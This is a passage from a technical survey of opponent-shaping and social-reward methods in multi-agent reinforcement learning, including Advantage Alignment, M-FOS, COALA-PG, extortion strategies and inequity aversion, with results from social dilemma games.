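Duque and colleagues claim that LOLA and LOQA perform Advantage Alignment implicitly. For LOQA, the shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's except that LOQA keeps the denominator, which multiplies each past advantage A₁(k) by one minus the predicted probability of the opponent's action at step k. If that predicted probability was 90%, LOQA gives the advantage a weight of 0.1, while Advantage Alignment gives it full weight.

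The theorem about LOLA is much weaker. It assumes that the log-probability gradients of the opponent's actions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. No ordinary policy satisfies this exactly, because the probabilities of cooperating and defecting must add up to 1, so their gradients point in opposite directions.

The printed proof also analyses the wrong term of the gradient, (∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂. LOLA drops this term, while LookAhead keeps it and does not learn to reciprocate. The same kind of calculation on LOLA's actual term would also produce products of the two players' advantages, so the methods are probably related, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

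According to a third theorem, Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria because the advantages there are zero. The proof uses the opponent's advantage averaged over agent 1's moves, whereas the update uses the advantage for the moves both players made. The two are equal when the players' moves are deterministic, but not when they are random. For example, if both players in Chicken cooperate half the time, agent 2 benefits whenever agent 1 cooperates, so the added term is not zero for an agent that remembers the last round.

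Where the theorem does hold, it also has a drawback. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, and the added term doesn't push agents away from it. Agents have to explore enough to avoid settling there, and in the IPD and Coin Game they received a reward for keeping some randomness in their play.

### From two players to a shared harvest

In a 16-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents whose recurrent networks read the whole history learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, on average over ten runs. In the 3×3 Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and a constant defector could not exploit them. They performed about as well as LOQA agents.

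The negotiation game tests continuous actions. Two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for an item that is worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids p against a bid of q for an item it values at v receives pv / max(5, p + q). The benchmark cooperator bids 5 for the items it values more and 1 for the rest, while the defector always bids 5. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the average payoffs per item are:

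| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2.17 | 1.33 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.33 | 1.50 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected. Their training was unstable, so the version with the best return was selected instead of the last one.

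For more than two players, Advantage Alignment replaces A₂(t) with the sum of all the other agents' advantages. The formula therefore does not identify which player helped or harmed the agent, or target the response at that player. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in a simulation of investment under climate risk.

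The original multi-player test was Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player Melting Pot version of Harvest with six bushes of apples, which the agents see as images. The researchers trained five copies of the current agent together with two earlier versions, then tested five copies alongside two unfamiliar agents that harvested greedily. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1, the results were:

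| Method | First scenario | Second scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO with summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

None of the other baselines averaged above 0.94 either. These scores are for the best of ten training runs, following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so they do not show how reliably the method works.

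The successful agents also behaved less cooperatively than one might expect from their score. With β = 1, they guarded individual bushes, fired at agents that came close and ate with moderate restraint. With β = 2, agents in most runs learned to move between bushes and leave some apples on each. They earned the highest return for the group, but greedy strangers exploited them and they did badly in the test. With β = 0.5, agents in most runs ate as fast as possible. The result shows that the method can handle images and seven players, but it is weak evidence of reciprocity because the winning policy protected the resource partly by excluding others.

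LOQA and Advantage Alignment also lack independent support so far. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left both out of the tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because neither passed their reproduction checks.

### Training against a best response

LOQA grew out of *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024), which predicts the opponent's behaviour with a neural network instead of a formula. Aghajohari and colleagues were concerned that, because LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, an opponent that keeps learning for longer might exploit them. Their agent instead trains against a "detective", an artificial opponent that tries to play the best reply to the agent's current policy.

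The detective needs information about the agent's policy. For each action it could take, it simulates several short continuations of the game, in which the agent faces an opponent that takes that action and then moves at random. The returns from these simulations are inputs to the detective's network. The agent can then differentiate through the detective's choices to learn how changing its own policy would change the detective's reply. The designer discards the detective after training. The method needs the rules of the game and the opponent's reward function, but no data on the real opponent.

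To test for exploitation, the researchers used a tree search that tries out many continuations against the agent before every move. The table gives average rewards per step in the 3×3 Coin Game:

| Agent | With itself | Against always defect | What the tree search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | -0.11 | Cooperates |
| POLA | 0.23 | -0.03 | Sometimes defects, and gains by it |
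| Always cooperate | 0.34 | -0.31 | |

Best Response Shaping gave a capable opponent a stronger incentive to cooperate than POLA did, but POLA retaliated more strongly against an opponent that always defected. The comparison is based on three runs of Best Response Shaping and six of POLA.

An important part of the cooperation comes from self-play, in which the agent also trains against a copy of itself. In symmetric games, this is provably equivalent to maximising the sum of both players' rewards. Without self-play, the agent learned a policy resembling extortion in Coin Game and did not cooperate with itself. In a six-round IPD, it opened with defection and then copied the other player, since a rational opponent would tolerate the first defection. Training against a best response can thus produce a policy that rewards others for cooperating, but here the agents needed a shared reward to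 cooperate with each other. The method has so far been limited to two players.

### Rewarding the agent for returning favours

Zhou and colleagues take another approach with agents they call Reciprocators, which receive an intrinsic reward for responding in kind. A Reciprocator estimates how much the other player's action changed the Reciprocator's expected return, compared with what that player would do on average. Call this I_in(t), and call the Reciprocator's effect on the other player I_out(t). The Reciprocator keeps a running balance,

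B(t) = B(t-1) + I_in(t) - I_out(t),

and receives the extra reward B(t-1) · I_out(t).

If both players of the standard IPD start at random, cooperating changes the other's return by +1 and defecting by -1. If the balance is 0 and the other player defects while the Reciprocator cooperates, the balance falls to -2. Defecting in the next round then raises the Reciprocator's reward by 2, and cooperating lowers it by 2. If the Reciprocator instead defects while the other player cooperates, the balance rises to +2, and cooperating in the next round earns the extra 2. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own effect on the other player from the balance keeps it from rewarding or punishing that player forever. Mutual cooperation leaves a balance of 0 unchanged, so it earns no extra reward by itself.

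The method needs every player's actions and rewards, but it makes no assumption about the other player's learning algorithm. In the IPD with exact gradients, a Reciprocator averaged -1.03 against a naive learner, which averaged -1.06. Both scores were close to those of full cooperation. LOLA again failed to reach full cooperation with a naive learner. Against M-FOS, the Reciprocator averaged -1.06 and M-FOS -0.98, so M-FOS gained only a small advantage.

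With sampled play, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the naive learner became predictable, its actions no longer differed from its average behaviour, so I_in shrank towards zero. The ordinary reward then dominated, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. When the partner responded by defecting more, the reciprocal reward grew again and restored cooperation. A fixed, hand-chosen weight on the reciprocal reward may therefore be too weak to keep a pair fully cooperative.

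In Coin Game, Reciprocators led naive learners to take more coins of their own colour. Pairs of Reciprocators averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, but part of that score may simply come from changing both players' rewards. Lee and colleagues also found that the released code passed their reproduction check in the IPD, but the published formula did not.

### What each method has to know

None of these newer methods needs the opponent's parameters in sampled play, but all of them need its rewards:

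| Method | Parameters | Policy | Rewards | Actions | Assumption about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, POLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learns by predictable gradient steps |
| LOLA, POLA with opponent modelling | No | Estimated from actions | Yes | Yes | Same |
| LOQA | No | Predicted from action values | Yes | Yes | Prefers actions with higher values |
| Advantage Alignment | No | Predicted from action values | Yes | Only through their effects | Same |
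| Best Response Shaping | No | No | Yes | No | Plays a best reply |
| Reciprocator | No | No | Yes | Yes | Learns from its own rewards |

Self-play makes the need to know an opponent's rewards seem less demanding than it is, because the training program already has every agent's rewards. In the negotiation game, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues made each agent's valuations public, since Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had information that the PPO agents lacked. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent with private preferences would have to infer the opponent's rewards from the opponent's behaviour, and a wrong guess could lead the agent to reward behaviour it meant to punish.

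## Training agents to influence learners over many episodes

An agent can also learn by trial and error how to influence an opponent. The designer has it play a repeated game, called an episode, against an opponent that has just started learning. The opponent updates its policy, the two play another episode, and this continues for perhaps 100 updates. The designer then adds up the agent's rewards over all these episodes, adjusts the agent to raise that total, and starts again with a new opponent.

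Write θ₁(m) and θ₂(m) for the two agents' parameters in episode m. Agent 1 maximises the expected value of

Σₘ V₁(θ₁(m), θ₂(m)),

where the sum runs over all M episodes, and agent 2's learning rule produces each θ₂(m+1) from what happened in episode m. The opponent's learning becomes one long outer game in which each episode is a single step. If the opponent keeps the same learning rule, the outer game has fixed rules, so agent 1 no longer faces a moving target. Standard reinforcement learning can then improve agent 1 without second derivatives, and agent 1 gets credit for an early sacrifice that pays off many episodes later.

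Meulemans and colleagues point out that several methods solve versions of this problem. They differ in how agent 1 chooses its policies:

- The Good Shepherd keeps one policy for the whole run.
- Meta-MAPG, a method from 2021, chooses a starting policy and then learns by ordinary gradient steps.
- M-FOS can choose a new policy for every episode.
- LOLA takes a single gradient step on a run that starts from both agents' current policies and lasts for one opponent update.

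### M-FOS

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced M-FOS in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. In the IPD, a small network reads the parameters of both players' memory-one policies and outputs agent 1's policy for the next episode. The opponent makes 100 updates per run. The researchers trained the network either with PPO or with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best networks found so far.

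In Coin Game, M-FOS does not have access to the opponent's parameters. One network processes a batch of games from the previous episode and passes a summary to a second network, which plays the next episode. SHAPER, the agent that Khan and colleagues tested in Coin Game, combines the two networks into one. ShapeLLM applies the same long-horizon training to language models.

The table gives average rewards per round in the IPD, with M-FOS first. M-MAML is Lu and colleagues' simplified version of Meta-MAPG.

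| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | -0.51, -2.14 | -0.75, -1.69 |
| LOLA | -1.03, -1.02 | -0.73, -2.09 |
| M-MAML | -0.84, -1.52 | -0.67, -1.86 |

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and PPO. Their main results use whichever method did better against each opponent, so M-FOS beats every opponent there by a wide margin. The full results are more mixed. Only the genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA, while PPO settled on something close to mutual cooperation.

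The naive learner scores -2.14, which is worse than the -2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. M-FOS achieves this by changing its policy while the learner is still moving towards the best reply to the previous one. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often, and then alternates between defecting and rewarding cooperation just enough to revive it.

M-FOS also planned ahead in matching pennies, where it won 0.20 per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won only 0.02. LOLA moved defensively towards the equilibrium, whereas M-FOS kept leading the learner back to positions that M-FOS could exploit. In a version of Chicken where a crash gives each player -100, after one update LOLA committed to driving straight. M-FOS gave way to it and lost 0.94 per round, but won 0.5 when it could also choose its opening policy. Two LOLA agents playing each other kept crashing and averaged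 -86.

In Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored -24.6. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.3 each. M-FOS may have scored well partly because an experienced agent can beat a beginner to every coin, a problem Khan and colleagues warn about. But Lu and colleagues also found that the PPO learner came to take a larger share of coins of its own colour, which suggests that M-FOS influenced what it learned.

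"Model-free" means M-FOS needs no equations for the opponent's learning rule. It still needs the opponent itself, or a good simulation, for a very large number of fresh runs. These repeated runs give it a big advantage over LOLA, which plays M-FOS only once and cannot observe how M-FOS changes between runs. Meulemans and colleagues did not test their own long-horizon method against LOLA because they considered the comparison unfair. The Cooperative AI Foundation also asks how anyone could use so many training episodes in settings such as driving, where mistakes may be deadly.

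If two M-FOS agents trained only against each other, each would again face a partner that changes for reasons it cannot observe. Lu and colleagues therefore start by pairing each agent with naive learners and gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. The resulting agents averaged -1.01 with each other and mostly played tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) accordingly treats M-FOS as two algorithms, one that usually learns to exploit naive learners and one that learns reciprocity in self-play. It is not obvious why learning to exploit naive learners should prepare agents to cooperate with each other.

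### A single policy for a population of learners

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, asked how much an agent could achieve with a policy that never changes. In 12 two-player games, they trained a memory-one policy to maximise its total return over 50 learning steps of a naive opponent. They did this either by differentiating through all 50 steps or by trying many slightly altered policies and moving towards those that earned more, which did not require access to the opponent's learning rule. In 11 of the games, the trained policy only matched the best of the alternatives, which included tit-for-tat and always defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all the alternatives.

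They also trained a policy to divide a common fund among four participants. Each participant decides how much of an endowment to contribute, the fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the policy pays it all out. With equal shares, a participant who contributes 1 gets back only 0.4 of it, so each earns more by contributing nothing. The trained policy raised total welfare more than four simple rules did, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The human result calls for some caution because 39% of the responses were filled in at random after participants dropped out, and were then excluded. The policy was trained to improve the participants' welfare, so this experiment does not show what a selfish agent would do with the same influence.

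### Extortion

A fixed policy that returns only part of a learner's cooperation can earn more against that learner than tit-for-tat would. Press and Dyson discovered a family of such policies, which they called extortionate (*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012).

Suppose an extortioner never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with probability 0.6 after a cooperation. If the other player cooperates in a share x of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6x of them in the long run, whatever strategy the other player uses. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of -2, the average gains are:

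- Other player: 2(0.6x) - x = 0.2x.
- Extortioner: 2x - 0.6x = 1.4x.

The other player's gain rises with x, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. It then gains 0.2 and the extortioner gains 1.4, compared with 1 each under mutual cooperation. The extortioner gains seven times as much as the other player at every value of x, so the other player can reduce the extortioner's gain only by reducing its own.

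More generally, an extortioner with reciprocity r gains (2 - r)/(2r - 1) times as much as the other player. At r = 1 the ratio is 1, and the policy is tit-for-tat apart from its first move. As r falls towards 1/2, the ratio grows without limit and the extortioner's gain approaches 1.5. Below 1/2, a learner stops cooperating. Press and Dyson's family also includes policies that depend on the extortioner's own last move. For example, cooperating with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.5 after CD, 0.3 after DC and 0 after DD enforces the same ratio of seven.

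M-FOS learned a policy close to extortion when Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that has access to M-FOS's next policy and plays nearly the best reply. M-FOS averaged -0.71, a gain of 1.29, and its payoffs were almost linearly related to the opponent's. Lu and colleagues believe it was the first learning algorithm to discover extortion. Extortion is the profitable option that remains because this opponent has no lag in its replies for M-FOS to exploit.

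People also give in to extortion under some conditions. In the laboratory games reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program outscored a generous one when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes research in which other people punish an extortioner at their own expense. The opponents in the M-FOS experiments did not learn to do this. The Foundation reports that M-FOS stopped extorting weaker learners only when its designers rewarded it for the average return of all players, and that it then led every opponent tested to full cooperation.

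Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If two players each cooperate 0.6 times as often as the other, both must have a long-run cooperation rate of zero. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that such strategies do not dominate evolving populations, despite their success against individual opponents.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Two extortioners that keep learning have a reason to leave mutual defection. Let q again be a player's chance of cooperating after a defection and r its reciprocity. The two players' long-run rates of cooperation, x and y, then depend on each other:

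x = q₁ + r₁y

y = q₂ + r₂x.

If player 1 raises q₁ slightly, x rises by 1/(1 - r₁r₂) times the change and y rises by r₂ times as much as x. Player 1's payoff is -2 + 2y - x, so its gain per unit of q₁ is

(2r₂ - 1)/(1 - r₁r₂).

With r₁ = r₂ = 0.6, this is 0.2/0.64, or about 0.31. Each player therefore gains by cooperating more, because the other reciprocates enough to make it worthwhile. An agent that learned extortion to steer naive learners thus gives other learners an incentive to cooperate, and has the same incentive itself when it meets another extortioner.

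The amount of cooperation this incentive produces depends on how reciprocity, r, changes as the players learn. While cooperation is rare, an ordinary gradient step mostly raises the chance of cooperating after a defection, which makes r smaller. Suppose both players start by cooperating with probability 0.6 after a cooperation and 0.01 after a defection. If they apply gradient steps directly to these probabilities, r falls to 1/2, the incentive disappears, and they end up cooperating in just under a quarter of rounds. If they store each probability as its log-odds, probabilities near 0 change slowly, so the chance of cooperating after a cooperation rises first and the players end up cooperating in about 99% of rounds. The argument therefore explains the first steps away from defection better than the final outcome.

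Meulemans and colleagues trained memory-one agents, whose policies are parameterized by log-odds, using exact gradients in 32 runs per setting. Learning-aware agents that trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started from pure defection. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they moved to cooperation. Lu and colleagues also obtained cooperation by gradually switching from naive learners to self-play.

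The switch was unnecessary if agents trained against both naive learners and learning-aware agents throughout. In these mixed groups, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape defection. Naive learners change during a run of episodes, unlike learning-aware agents, so training with them lets an agent see that rewarding cooperation produces more of it.

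The mixture also stops mutual defection from being an equilibrium. When everyone always defects, an agent in a mixed group gains by sometimes cooperating after a partner has cooperated while it defected, because this teaches naive learners to cooperate. Agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation first learned to steer the naive learners and later to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because another policy steers naive learners faster. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

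The same account offers an explanation of why LOLA cooperates. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. After only one or a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, so the agent responds both to a learner it can influence and to another agent like itself. After 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real opponent. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead did poorly, but each one's policy extorted a new naive learner. Mixing in the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy improved the pairs' returns. Looking further ahead can thus make LOLA worse at cooperating even if it predicts naive learners correctly.

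### COALA-PG and the credit for influence

Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) for games too large for exact gradients. It addresses a problem caused by the way reinforcement learners usually play many games at once and average over them before each update.

Suppose the agent and a naive learner play B games in parallel. After each episode, the learner makes one update from all B games and uses the new policy in all of them. An action by the agent in one game affects that game's rewards at once. It has only about 1/B of the influence on the learner's update, but the update affects all B later games. The correct gradient is

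E[ Σ_b Σₜ ∇₁ log π₁(a_b,t | h_b,t) · ( C_b,t / B + F_t ) ],

where a_b,t is the agent's action in game b at step t and h_b,t is its history, including earlier episodes. C_b,t is the agent's reward from that step to the end of the current episode of game b. F_t is its reward from all later episodes, averaged over the B games.

For example, let B be 16, and suppose that cooperating costs the agent 1 in the current game but changes the learner's update so that later rewards rise by 3/16 in each of the 16 games. The later gain totals 3, which exceeds the cost, so the agent should cooperate. COALA-PG gives the action a weight of -1/16 + 3/16, or 0.125. M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its rule from the published code, does not divide the current reward by B. It gives a weight of -1 + 3/16, or about -0.81, which pushes the agent to defect. An ordinary policy gradient applied to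 each game separately has the same imbalance, and the error grows with batch size. The original M-FOS results in the IPD avoid this problem because they use exact returns.

COALA-PG's gradient estimate is correct on average and requires neither the opponent's parameters nor second derivatives. It uses only the agent's own rewards, whereas LOQA, Advantage Alignment and the Reciprocator also need the opponent's. But the training program must distinguish naive learners from learning-aware partners, because games against the latter are independent of one another and require the ordinary policy gradient.

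The agents use a recurrent network that reads the history of all episodes so far, while naive learners see only the current episode. Nobody tells the agent which kind of partner it has. In the sampled IPD, each run lasted 20 episodes of 10 rounds. COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners encouraged them to cooperate, then defected towards the end of the run. When three quarters of their partners were naive learners, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule or the ordinary policy gradient ended up defecting, although they had the same network and partners. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together with naive learners, both earned about 85% of the gain from mutual cooperation.

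The second environment is CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a small grid that both players see in full. Dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 per step. The probability that an apple appears falls from 1 when the river is clean to 0 when it has three patches of dirt. Players can freeze each other for five steps. Each episode starts with three patches of dirt, so one player must clean before either can eat.

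Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned more than M-FOS and ordinary policy-gradient agents. They led the learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less, but the learners also earned more than they did with the other agents. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and attacked less than agents trained by the other methods. These results are useful evidence that the method works when cooperation takes many steps, though they come from five runs per method in a two-player game with no hidden information. In the mixed groups, the naive learners also started as copies of the current learning-aware agents, because learners starting from scratch would have taken too long to learn the game.

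Training requires many rounds, even in the IPD. Each update used 128 partners, with 16 parallel games per partner and 200 rounds per game, or about 410,000 rounds in total.

### Adapting within a single game

Weis and colleagues propose a simpler way to obtain the same pressures. An agent that reads the whole history of a game can adapt to its partner during the game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent behaves like a fast naive learner, so its partner can learn to extort it. Ordinary training also changes the agent's parameters slowly across many games. One agent can therefore act as both the fast learner and the slow, learning-aware one, so the designer does not have to create two kinds of agent.

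To make agents adapt, the researchers had them play half their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one player with five random probabilities. The agents had to work out from the moves whom they were facing. The researchers used two training algorithms:

- Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy-gradient method.
- Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses actions in proportion to the network's predicted probability times exp(βQ). The resulting games become new training data.

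With either algorithm, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten runs. They defected when there were no random players, and also when each agent was told either its random partner's probabilities or that its partner was a learning agent. Meeting varied partners is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows its partner's type can learn to play differently against random players and learning agents, so it can still learn to defect against learning agents, as it does when there are no random players.

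The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism one stage at a time. An agent trained only against random players learned to find a good reply to each within a game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With payoffs shifted so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, the new agent averaged about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. The PPI extortioner got more than its opponent but less than it would have from mutual cooperation. When two extortioners trained together, the PPI agents moved to cooperation. The A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back to defection.

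These stages show that mutual extortion can produce cooperation, but they don't prove that it does so in the mixed group. Some random players reciprocate, and the best reply to them is to cooperate. The agents may also cooperate with partners they cannot distinguish from these reciprocators. Removing the random players takes away both the need to adapt and the experience with reciprocators, so that comparison cannot separate the two explanations. For PPI, it also changes the pretraining data. Play within games early in training does favour the researchers' account, since the learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more. A test with only non-reciprocating random players would be more decisive.

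Weis and colleagues conclude that their approach offers a "scalable path" to cooperation, because large foundation models already learn in context and train on varied data. Their experiments used only the two-player IPD and recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. Drawing five random numbers can produce any memory-one player in the IPD, but random parameters in a game like Cleanup would mostly produce players that wander aimlessly. A designer would therefore have to build a varied set of competent partners for such a game, and the right mixture is unknown.

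Larger networks might also undermine the result in the IPD. The game always ends after 100 rounds, so players who reason perfectly would defect in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues assume that their networks are too small for the fixed ending to matter, but a more capable model could count the rounds. A first test of scaling could repeat the experiment with larger networks and compare games of fixed and random length.

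## Adding social terms to the reward: inequity aversion and influence

Most of the methods so far change how an agent learns. Another approach keeps ordinary policy-gradient learning but changes the agent's goal by adding an intrinsic reward to the one the environment gives. The agent learns to maximise the sum, but researchers judge the group by the environment's rewards alone. Hughes and colleagues add a penalty for receiving more or less reward than the other agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for changing what the other agents do.

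### Envy and guilt in a single round

Hughes and colleagues start from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It accounts for the behaviour of people in laboratory games who give up money to make the outcome more equal. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ - α/(N-1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ - rᵢ, 0) - β/(N-1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ - rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The first sum measures how far player i is behind the others, and the second how far it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simple models of envy, with weight α, and guilt, with weight β.

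In a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs differ only when one player cooperates and the other defects, and then they differ by 3. Player 1's utility is therefore:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | -1 | -3 - 3α |
| **Player 1 defects** | -3β | -2 |

Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator only if β is at least 1/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any weights, because defecting is always the best reply to a defector. When β is above 1/3, the players in effect face a Stag Hunt, and cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates with a probability above (1 + 3α)/(3α + 3β). With β = 0.5, this threshold is 2/3 without envy (α = 0) and 5/6 with an equal weight on envy (α = 0.5). Envy therefore makes cooperation harder to start in this game, because it lowers the reward for cooperating with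 a defector.

In larger groups, guilt also depends on how many others cooperate. In the earlier five-player example, each cooperator gives up 1 and gives each of the other four players 0.5. A player who defects while k others cooperate gains 1 and ends up 1.5 ahead of each of those k players. Without envy, cooperating is the better choice only if β is at least 8/(3k). This threshold is 2/3 if all four others cooperate, 4/3 if two do, and 8/3 if only one does. So guilt can sustain cooperation in a group that already cooperates, but it gives players little reason to be the first to cooperate in a group of defectors.

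### Comparing running totals

In Cleanup and Harvest, two agents that eat equally often will rarely eat at the same step. A comparison of rewards at each step would register inequality whenever anyone ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each agent j has a running total that fades over time,

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t-1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At every step, agent i receives

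uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) - α/(N-1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) - eᵢ(t), 0) - β/(N-1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) - eⱼ(t), 0).

Every agent has to see every other agent's smoothed rewards, so the method needs the same private information as LOQA or Advantage Alignment.

In a search over weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight, β, is far below the 1/3 that the single round requires, but the two numbers are not comparable because smoothing penalizes an agent for the same apple many times. If γλ were 0.95, for example, eating an apple would add 1 to the agent's total at once, 0.95 at the next step and so on, or 20 over time. An agent that stayed ahead of everyone else throughout would then lose 20 × 0.05 = 1, the apple's full reward.

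The penalty also arrives earlier than the damage from defecting, which in both games comes so late that a learner has trouble connecting it with its own actions. Guilt and envy change the reward within a few steps of an agent eating an apple, and Hughes and colleagues compare them to an early warning system.

The two terms prompt different behaviour. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this lets the others eat. An envious agent can reduce its penalty by fining whoever is ahead, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Fining doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, however, the players who get ahead are those who take the most apples, so the fines punish overharvesting when it happens.

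### Results with five players

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Selfish A3C agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, when all five agents were guilty, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was much higher. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt brought a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined the others when they overharvested, and they learned to leave apples on the trees.

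Jaques and colleagues, who used the same games, list final collective rewards of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse agents, compared with 89 and 485 for selfish A3C agents. The Harvest score understates how many apples grew, because each successful fine lowers the group's total reward by 51. Hughes and colleagues call cooperating through fines grossly inefficient, and note that people in laboratory games also waste resources on punishment.

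"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" tested whether early warning mattered by delaying the intrinsic reward. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy led to effective policing in Harvest only if it coincided with the overharvesting. This is good evidence that the agents depend on a prompt signal, since delaying a penalty changes its timing far more than its size. The result doesn't show that farsighted selfish agents would have cooperated without the penalty. Cleanup's payoff curves imply that an agent does better over the whole game by free-riding while others clean.

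A separate test checked what the guilt and envy terms do when agents cannot gain by cooperating. Two agents were placed in separate rooms with unequal supplies of apples, and one of them could press a button to change the other's supply. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents gave apples away, even from their own store. Envious agents used the button to remove the richer agent's apples, though they gained none. So guilt and envy actually change the agents' goals, and envy supports cooperation only where the agents it harms happen to be the defectors.

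### When the comparison misleads

Later researchers have had trouble getting the same benefit from inequity aversion. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained inequity-averse agents with PPO in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where every agent sees the whole map. In Cleanup, agents with a strong guilt weight stopped eating in all three tuning runs, so the researchers used a weak one. In a seven-player Harvest, the group's average return was -1,935, a total that only fines can produce. The weights used there had done best in the tuning runs but failed in eight new runs, which suggests that the method is fragile.

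This was not an exact replication, since the learning algorithm and maps were different and training lasted 5 million steps. Jaques and colleagues, whose A3C agents played the original games, took up to 350 million steps just to phase in their social reward. But the method itself is also a plausible cause of the failure. Running totals count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river seems far behind one that has just eaten, even though apples will soon grow for both.

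Mohamed and colleagues' remedy is to add an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn next. Their agents also don't need to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what the others observe and do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In five-player Cleanup, each agent in these groups took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their collective return was about 12% lower than the 1,530 of the most productive groups, whose agents earned a bonus for the others' average reward. In those groups, two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

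The remedy failed when agents could see only a 15×15 window, as in the original experiments. An agent judging another's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map saw inequality that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed in inequity-averse groups. Removing the estimate of future earnings restored some of the cooperation. The method still assumes that agents can see each other's observations during training, which strangers would have little reason to share.

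Inequity aversion has a further problem when the agents differ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has an earlier conviction and so gets five more years whatever happens:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | -1, -6 | -3, -5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, -8 | -2, -7 |

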